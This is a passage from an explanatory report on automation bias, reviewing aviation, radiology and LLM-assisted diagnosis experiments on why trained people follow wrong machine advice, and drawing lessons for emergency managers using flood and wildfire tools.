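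Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had been absent. These false memories may help explain the gap between the pilots' questionnaire answers and their engine shutdowns. A pilot who believes that a fire message needs confirming, and who has just shut down an engine, may well assume that he confirmed it. Debriefings could mislead emergency agencies in the same way. The emergency manager who evacuated Millside might sincerely recall having looked at the river gauge, and only a log of which pages were open would show whether the memory was accurate.

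The engine-fire test had no comparison group, because pilots without the alerting system would have received no message to follow. Aviation Today describes a separate experiment in which 25 per cent of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

### Students with and without an aid

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center published a more controlled comparison, in which half of the 80 undergraduate participants had help from an automated aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while also watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. If the student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to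 normal after ten seconds.

The session contained 100 such events. The aid announced most of them correctly, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Its users knew it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Omission errors on the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
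| Commission errors on the 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 (65%) | none possible |
| Overall score, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The comparison in the second row is the important one, because both groups faced identical events and neither received a prompt. Students who had grown used to prompts missed about 13 times as many. Poor vigilance in general can't account for that, since the unaided students were just as capable of boredom. (The unaided group's 3 per cent looks oddly low beside its record on ordinary events because Skitka's team scored the six more leniently, counting any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing.)

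The aid still improved the overall score. Its users gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed. If people kept using it the same way, the aid would stop improving the score once it failed on roughly one event in five. Like the earlier accuracy formula, this calculation treats all errors as equally bad.

The students underrated the aid. They estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. They also knew that the gauges were never wrong, yet they followed almost two-thirds of the aid's bad instructions. A label warning that a flood tool can be wrong is therefore unlikely to be enough, because these students already believed that their aid made mistakes.

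To find out whether earlier participants had seen the gauges and discounted them or had never looked, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. The students generally chose the more reliable source. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but there was no overall preference for either.

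Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator happened mostly because participants failed to check. This supports putting the river gauge on the same screen as the flood map. But the scenario removed the joystick and the time pressure as well as the need to search, and few emergency managers know the percentage reliability of anything on their screens. Later laboratory work also found that some people looked at the contradictory reading and still followed the machine.

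### Adding a second person

The obvious safeguard is to have a second person monitoring. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a study published in 2000, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" could press the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

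Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

If the two members of a pair had watched independently, the pair would have missed an event only when both of them did. By a rough calculation from the overall average of 1.85 misses, people working alone would then have missed about 2.6 of the six events and pairs about 1.1. With 48 of each, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a gap that large, so the study rules out two independent checks. It does not show that a second person is useless, because the researchers could easily have overlooked a small benefit.

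A parallel experiment at NASA Ames also found automation bias among professional pilots in two-person crews, but it included no solo pilots for comparison.

The researchers also tried three remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did telling participants that they must check every instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with the ordinary instructions, but had no effect on omission errors.

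The result is evidence against treating a deputy's presence on a command team as a check. A deputy who watches the same map, has other jobs to do and must persuade someone else to act is in much the same position as the student co-pilot. It would make more sense to give one person a different source of information, such as the incoming calls or the river gauges, and to free that person from other work while a decision is pending. The experiment did not test that arrangement, so the suggestion is based only on reasoning about why the pairs failed.

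### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Three pilots were in the cockpit when a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, then cut thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The aircraft slowed until its wings could no longer hold it up. Nine people died. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* records that all three pilots were among them.

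According to Dekker's human-factors report on the accident, the crew had no flag, light or warning for the altimeter fault, and no cockpit indication was unique to the autothrottle's landing mode. The crew did have other information, because their airspeed display showed the speed falling and the nose was rising as the autopilot worked to hold the aircraft on its path to the runway. In AeroSafety World's (2010) timeline, the throttles went to idle about a minute and a half before the stall warning, and 24 seconds before the warning the speed dropped below 144 knots.

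The approach made the fault hard to see. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, so it had to descend from 2,000 feet to reach the normal glidepath. A crew that needs to lose height expects the engines to be at idle. FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* reports that the Safety Board found this descent "obscured" the change of mode.

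Two other crews had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft during the previous 48 hours. Albright (2016), in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, writes that both noticed the mode change, the falling speed and the raised nose. He adds that Boeing knew the altimeter could cause this fault but had reasoned that the cockpit gave crews enough warning. This proved true for the first two crews but not for the third. An agency should not assume that staff who have caught a tool's known fault twice will catch it again, especially if they are busier.

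The crash is an imperfect example of automation bias. The autothrottle acted on its own instead of giving advice, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the Safety Board blamed a "convergence of circumstances". These included the crew's departures from standard procedure, chiefly their failure to act on signs that they should abandon the landing. But the crew, like the students when their aid gave no alert, missed a problem that the automation had not flagged, even though the evidence was displayed.

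### AI advice to pilots

Aviation regulators are now writing rules for AI in the cockpit, and they have adopted the main lesson of this research. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warned in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities that operators may over-trust or under-trust an AI system's output, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that authorities ask whether the role a system assigns to people is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

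In the paper, the scrutiny a tool needs depends on how people use it. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such checks, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. This principle is sensible, but people who intend to check may not do so. The pilots in the engine-fire study would have sincerely promised to verify the message. A regulator or emergency agency that sets a lower standard for a tool because staff are said to check its output needs evidence that they do.

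None of this is settled law yet. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists human factors among the subjects the specifications cover. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a further draft that extends its guidance to operations where the human user may be remote or absent.

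*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, argues for a firmer limit on AI systems, which should present pilots only with options, never a fixed outcome, and show how they selected the options and how confident they are in each. The associations have an interest in keeping pilots in charge, and the paper reports no experiments. Simulator studies of icing and flight-diversion advice are more relevant to the proposal than the engine-fire test. Offering several options might reduce commission errors by making people choose, but it would do little to prevent omission errors if the right option wasn't on the list.

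In an EASA survey, aviation professionals rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of eight hypothetical uses. This caution is only mildly reassuring, because cautious views had little effect on what pilots did in the engine-fire experiment.

### From the cockpit to a disaster

The error rates do not apply to emergency management, but some of the behaviour probably does. Professional pilots and students did different tasks, yet both groups followed wrong messages they could have checked. There is little reason to think that an incident commander's training protects against this when a pilot's does not. Pilots train repeatedly on the same aircraft and know what a fire looks like on its instruments, whereas a commander may never have seen a fire quite like the current one.

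Checking was also far easier in the simulators, where participants only had to glance at the contradictory reading. It takes more effort in a case like Millside, which should make errors more common. Other differences should make errors less common. An emergency manager may have hours to decide, while the students had ten seconds. Users may also become wary of tools that fail more often than a cockpit computer, as perhaps happened with the false alarms in Copenhagen.

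The hardest difference to deal with is the quality of the contrary evidence. The students' gauges were always right, so any disagreement meant the aid was wrong. A commander's reports arrive late, cover only part of the scene and are sometimes mistaken. Suppose a flood tool is right 94 per cent of the time, like the students' aid, and callers' reports of flooding are right 80 per cent of the time. The formula used above for the drone experiment shows that when the tool and a caller disagree, the tool is right about four times in five. A manager who always followed the tool would usually be correct, but there would still be a one-in-five chance that water was entering the caller's house. If a missed evacuation is more than about four times as bad as a needless one, the manager should evacuate Ferry Lane because of the call.

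## How often do clinicians follow wrong machine advice?

In experiments, clinicians often accept wrong machine advice when they have no independent way to check it. A radiologist who doubts a computer's reading of a mammogram, for example, can only look at the same mammogram again, whereas the students in the aviation experiments had an infallible gauge to consult. Experience reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The rate in ordinary hospital work is much less certain.

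### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard categories for breast images, which help doctors decide what to do next. With each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested, but the AI was a sham. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

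The table shows the results with each group's average experience and size. The experience figures come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and the group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Readers | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
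|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers rated more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced readers, but still got more than half wrong. Only five readers were very experienced, so a different five might have done noticeably better or worse. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers, and was surprised that they swayed the experts too.

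Inexperienced readers may have accepted fewer than 80 per cent of the wrong suggestions, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader could reject the suggested one but choose another that was also wrong. The 60-point fall in accuracy compares wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading, so it does not measure the harm that wrong advice did. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60 per cent of the images correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

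The readers also got nearly a fifth of the images wrong when the suggestion was right. Someone who copied every suggestion in the set of 40 would have scored 70 per cent. If the percentages in the table apply to that set, the inexperienced readers scored about 62 per cent, and the very experienced readers, who averaged fifteen years' experience, scored about 71 per cent.

### Ten right suggestions in a row

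The error-free opening gave readers a reason to trust the system. Suppose a reader starts with no idea how accurate it is and treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n right suggestions out of n, the reader should expect the next one to be right with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With n = 10 this is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. After those ten suggestions, the system was right only 70 per cent of the time. A system with 70 per cent accuracy would get its first ten suggestions right less than 3 per cent of the time, so the readers had a misleading sample and no way of knowing it. Part of their deference was a sensible inference from that sample. The rest is harder to excuse, because the images they were reading contained the evidence against each wrong suggestion.

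Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who come to trust such a system might "stop critically engaging with the AI results", according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Readers got faster as the session went on, which could reflect growing trust or just practice.

A vendor's demonstration or a quiet season can mislead an emergency agency in the same way. A tool that is wrong a quarter of the time will still get every case right in about one in 18 runs of ten cases. The flood tool that had been right all season before Millside may have been used only on easy days.

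The staged error rate is the main reason for caution about the results. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

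The number of bad ratings depends on both how often the system gives wrong advice and how often readers follow it. Of every 100 images they read in the experiment, the very experienced readers misrated about 16 after a wrong suggestion. If the system had been wrong on only 2 images in 100, and they had misrated the same share of those, the figure would have been about 1 in 100. But that share might change, because readers who noticed several errors in the experiment may have become more careful, while readers using a nearly perfect system might stop checking. The experiment therefore exaggerates the number of bad ratings to expect in practice, but it could understate the chance that a reader follows any single wrong suggestion.

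A high error rate is also more realistic for emergency software than for mammography. In the Copenhagen dispatch trial, more than four in five alerts were false. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, installed in hundreds of American hospitals, that missed two-thirds of cases and had a false alert rate of 88 per cent.

### Readings with and without the machine

The experiment could not test how clinicians respond when a machine makes no suggestion, because the sham system suggested a category for every image. A 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, did test this. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it.

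These were omission errors, and the unaided readings show that the AI caused them. Eye-tracking helps explain them, since readers looked at the cancers less often and more briefly when the AI had not marked them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. That fits Skitka's conclusion from the flight simulator that people mostly fail to check, though here too the researchers used few readers and an unusually high share of errors.

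*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment on false alarms, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent without the AI. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers.

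These experts ignored the false alarms, whereas the mammography experts followed many of the wrong categories. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect the task, because a reader can recognise a normal variation in an artery at the spot an AI has marked, but the choice between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories is less clear.

### Trained physicians and a language model

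A language model gives its advice as fluent argument, with no marked spot for the reader to inspect. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how physicians handle such advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

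All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of them received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

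| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The scores are averages over all six cases, so if the whole loss in reasoning score fell on the three cases with planted errors, it was about 28 points on each of those. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups did, which suggests that those who read the flawed advice lost more than the average.

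Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, but not whether training reduced it. The trial also had no group working without the model. Like the mammography experiment, it compares performance with good and bad advice, so it does not show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation study of 223 health professionals that suggests they may have, because wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

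In their next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the assessments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). Because both groups received the errors, the trial does not measure how much harm wrong advice does. The ratings help only where the other models do not make the same mistake.

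Physicians can also fail to use good advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, which would be under-reliance, and that some had written poor prompts, but they tested neither explanation.

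Sánchez suggests why physicians might err in both directions. Checking a spot on an image is easy, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so physicians cannot readily tell when to accept the model's answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, it should also apply to machine-written situation reports.

### Students and qualified radiographers

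*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers before and after they saw an AI's advice, so it shows how much right or wrong advice helped or harmed their accuracy. In an online survey, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take and often interpret X-rays, each judged whether up to three examinations of arms and hands showed anything abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its verdict and percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

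| | Students | Qualified staff |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |
| Said the AI's verdict had changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |

The qualified staff changed their minds less often than the students, but they gained slightly more from right advice and lost less than half as much from wrong advice. They behaved like the discerning manager in the earlier arithmetic rather than the wary one. However, the final scores on wrong advice come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified staff, so the gap between the groups could be due to chance. Accuracy was low throughout, perhaps because participants worked on their own devices and two in five used a mobile phone.

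Even this poor AI raised participants' overall accuracy from 52 per cent to 61, slightly above the AI's own 57 per cent. This is probably because people and the AI tended to fail on different images. Before seeing any advice, participants were right on 62 per cent of the examinations that the AI got wrong, but on only 49 per cent of those it got right. A human check is most useful when people do well on the cases the machine gets wrong, and an agency could test whether they do by having staff and software assess the same past incidents separately.

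Taking part also lowered people's trust in AI, from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified staff, on a scale from 0 to 5. Three examinations with a mediocre system were enough to lower it, whereas the mammography readers began with ten examples of perfect advice.

### Do laboratory studies overstate the problem?

In many experiments on automation bias, people do unfamiliar work with nothing at stake. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue that this explains much of the effect. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to examine the advice. Two more tested people with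 medical knowledge, but on tasks outside their work.

Where experts did tasks that they really perform, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found none were also of this kind. (The breakdown adds up to ten studies with some evidence of bias, not nine.)

The pattern is suggestive, but a count of studies cannot show whether it comes from the people or the tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future from incomplete data, which is harder than judging what is already there and may itself increase reliance on a machine. Emergency managers make such predictions whenever they act on a flood or wildfire forecast. Their expertise should make them less prone to automation bias than online volunteers, but the task may make them more prone to it.

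The mammography experiment is the obvious evidence to set against the survey. Its participants were radiologists doing a version of their own job, and wrong suggestions misled even those with fifteen years' experience. The experiment therefore addresses the objection about expertise, but not the one about motive, because a wrong rating harmed nobody.

Evidence from patient care comes closer to answering both questions. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. The acceptance rate is well below the error rates in the mammography experiment, as Ziadeh and Knoche would expect.

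The best evidence that AI support helps in practice comes from the MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews. The trial assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44 per cent less reading.

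MASAI also provides evidence on omission errors. If radiologists had often missed cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have been found between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so there was no sign of this. But these rates show only the net effect. The AI may have caused radiologists to miss some cancers while helping them find a larger number of others, and the trial did not count how often they made an error by following the AI.

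The laboratory studies probably overstate the harm automation bias causes where a good tool is in regular use. They are better evidence that experts are susceptible to following a tool when it is wrong. That susceptibility matters more for emergency agencies, because few of them have software tested nearly as thoroughly as the Swedish screening programme's.

### From the clinic to the command post

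Assessing storm damage from aerial pictures is the emergency task most like reading a mammogram, because the official can look at the same picture the software analyzes. Given the mammography results, it is reasonable to expect that inexperienced assessors will tend to adopt the software's suggested damage category, though later inspections can show how often this happens.

As with Ferry Lane, the missed cancers were not flagged, but the image readers had the evidence on their screens. If trained readers look less carefully at an unmarked part of an image, officials are unlikely to search for a gauge in a district the map shows as safe.

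The physicians in Qazi's first trial were under mild time pressure, with an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while a dispatcher may have one minute. They also received complete cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations that unfold as the physician gathers information. An incident commander's information keeps changing, so advice that was right when given can be wrong an hour later. Trauma teams would be a closer match, because their patients' condition may change by the minute.

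The clinicians in these experiments decided alone, as an incident commander often must, but none of them were accountable for the result. Dratsch thinks people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. If so, commanders might follow wrong advice less often than the radiologists did. But accountability can also make it safer for commanders to agree with the machine, since one who overrules a correct evacuation warning will have more to explain than one who follows a false alarm.

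Clinicians also see far more cases than emergency managers do, so a screening radiologist can learn over hundreds of images where a tool tends to fail. A county emergency manager may order an evacuation once in several years, and will usually have to judge a tool on fewer real decisions than the ten that misled the radiologists.

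## Why do trained people defer, and what makes it worse?

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the radiologists who adopted a sham system's categories had the training to do better. Researchers offer three main explanations for why such people defer. Other tasks may take up the attention they need for checking, checking may take too much time or effort, or they may trust the machine more than its reliability justifies. All three explanations fit many cases, but they lead to different predictions about when people will defer most.

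### Three explanations

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains deference mainly by how people divide their attention. People with several things to watch look less at whatever seems to need it least, such as a machine that usually works. If this is right, we would expect them to defer most when they are busy, and they may miss information that contradicts the machine even when it is on the screen.

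Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that people also showed automation bias when they had only one task. These tasks usually involved diagnosis, and the machine's answers were complicated to check. This suggests that a quiet operations centre offers little protection against the bias if confirming a flood forecast means ringing three people and comparing their readings. They caution that few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

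*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) offers the third explanation, which is overtrust, or trust that exceeds what the system can do. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People need trust because nobody can fully understand a complex system or supervise it constantly. One example of overtrust in the paper is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

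Trust can also be too general, which Lee and See call a lack of specificity. An emergency manager may trust a flood tool everywhere, even if it is excellent on the main river and poor on the creeks. If their account is right, people's reliance should follow their beliefs about the system, and they should rely on it less after seeing it fail.

A simple inequality shows how the explanations fit together. Checking a recommendation is worth the trouble if

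(1 − q) · d · H > C

Here q is the person's estimate of the probability that the advice is right, d is the chance that a check would reveal an error, H is the harm that catching the error would prevent, and C is what the person gives up to make the check. Overtrust raises q, and complicated checks raise C. A heavy workload also raises C, because a busy person gives up more to check, and it lowers d, because a distracted person may look at the evidence without taking it in.

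Suppose an emergency manager thinks a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, a check would reveal nine errors in ten, and following a wrong recommendation would cause 200 units of harm. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.9 × 200 = 9 units. If the manager comes to believe the tool is right 99 per cent of the time, the benefit falls to 1.8 units. If the burden of checking is equivalent to 5 units of harm, a check is worth making in the first case but not in the second. Managers don't do this calculation during an emergency, but it shows that skipping a check can be reasonable. An agency therefore cannot tell from a skipped check alone whether the manager had good reason to skip it.

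The students in the NASA-funded flight simulator underrated their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions, which is a problem for the trust account. Their results don't fit a simple version of the attention account either. If they had shifted attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept the target better centred than students without the aid, but Skitka found no significant difference. Students with the aid also found the session just as difficult and reported just as much effort.

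### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could separate the explanations better because their software logged every reading that participants opened. In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students learned to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and passed a test on its faults. On the second day, 42 of them had an aid that diagnosed each fault and 14 worked without one. The researchers told the 42 that the aid was not perfectly reliable and asked them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

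Eighteen of the 42 students who used the aid (43 per cent) accepted its wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The effort required to verify a diagnosis made a modest difference to checking. While the aid was working properly, its users made 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex. But effort cannot explain most of these commission errors, because 11 of the 18 students had already opened every reading they needed.

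Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their usual speed.

To find out what such people had noticed, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Of the eleven who accepted it, six had not checked everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the display had shown it to be much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

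Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of error is, but the result favours the attention account. It also weakens the case for putting the river gauge on the same screen as the flood map, because a manager could find the reading more easily and still not take it in. A computer log showing that the manager opened the gauge page would not prove that they had done so.

### Long runs of correct advice

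The second experiment also tested how experience with an aid affects the next decision. Half of the students received 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and half received 20. Some students in each half had also seen the aid fail once at the start.

| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct | After 20 correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid had not failed before | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
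| Aid had failed once at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Trust grew over the first three half-hour blocks among students who had seen only correct diagnoses, but commission errors did not. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than those who had seen 5. Seeing a single failure had a much clearer effect, and the difference between 20.5 and 4.5 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

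After an early failure, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust, but their checking did not fall correspondingly. Over the session, they opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among students who had seen no failure. This fits poorly with the trust account, under which checking should fall as trust recovers.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes a mismatch in the opposite direction. Of the six studies it reviews, only one, by Klingbeil and others, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that experiment, people's stated trust fell more than their reliance did. In both experiments, stated trust changed more than behaviour did.

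The engineering students used their aid for a few hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years. A researcher reports in *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (Tech Policy Press) that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures for this finding, so the long-term effect is plausible but poorly measured.

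### Why a better tool's errors can be harder to catch

A reliable tool gives its users few chances to see it fail, and the engineering students who had seen a failure were much better at catching the next one. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If a tool is right with probability r and its errors are independent, the chance that a user sees no failure in 20 recommendations is r²⁰. Suppose users behave like the students, and that any one failure protects them as well as an early one did. The chance that a user follows the next wrong recommendation is then

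0.205 · r²⁰ + 0.045 · (1 − r²⁰)

If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, about 12 per cent of users see no failure in 20 recommendations, and the chance that a user follows the next wrong one is about 6.5 per cent. If the tool is right 99 per cent of the time, 82 per cent see no failure, and that chance rises to about 17.6 per cent. The more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but users are nearly three times as likely to follow each one.

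The better tool is still safer overall, at least if all errors are equally harmful. Out of 1,000 recommendations, people would follow about six or seven wrong ones from the worse tool and fewer than two from the better one. An agency shouldn't choose the worse tool to keep its staff alert.

The calculation assumes that users find out when the tool is wrong. In the simulation they did, because a warning light stayed red after the wrong repair. An emergency manager who orders an evacuation may wait hours to learn whether the advice was right, or never get a clear answer. Users of real tools will probably have noticed only some of the tools' errors, which pushes the chance of following the next wrong recommendation back towards 20 per cent.

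### Time pressure

The explanations based on attention and on the effort of checking both imply that people in a hurry will defer more. The evidence is mixed, and the most informative recent study shows that the answer can depend on what researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

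The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, a threshold that matters for one kind of DNA test. They counted a case as automation bias if someone was correct without the AI but wrong when given its incorrect estimate.

| Estimates made with the AI | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments reversed to match a wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
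| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its estimate) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The pathologists relied on the AI slightly more when rushed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but they were no more likely to abandon a correct judgment. When they did abandon one, their final answers were further from the truth under the countdown. That difference could easily be due to chance, because there were 19 such cases each with and without the countdown, and the results varied widely.

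The rate of about 7 per cent understates how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it, because the denominator includes every estimate made with the AI, even those where the AI was right. But some of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency between one attempt and the next, since specialists often disagree about tumour percentages and nobody repeated the estimates without the AI.

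The AI also made estimates more accurate on average. Under the countdown, the average error was 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 without it, so relying on a machine under time pressure can be a sensible way to cope.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier finding by Rice and Keller (2009). Operators who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure had reduced their under-reliance, but the same readiness to comply would lower accuracy if the aid were poor.

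*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports two visual-search experiments in which time pressure brought no overall benefit and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rastogi's volunteers rejected fewer wrong predictions when they had less time.

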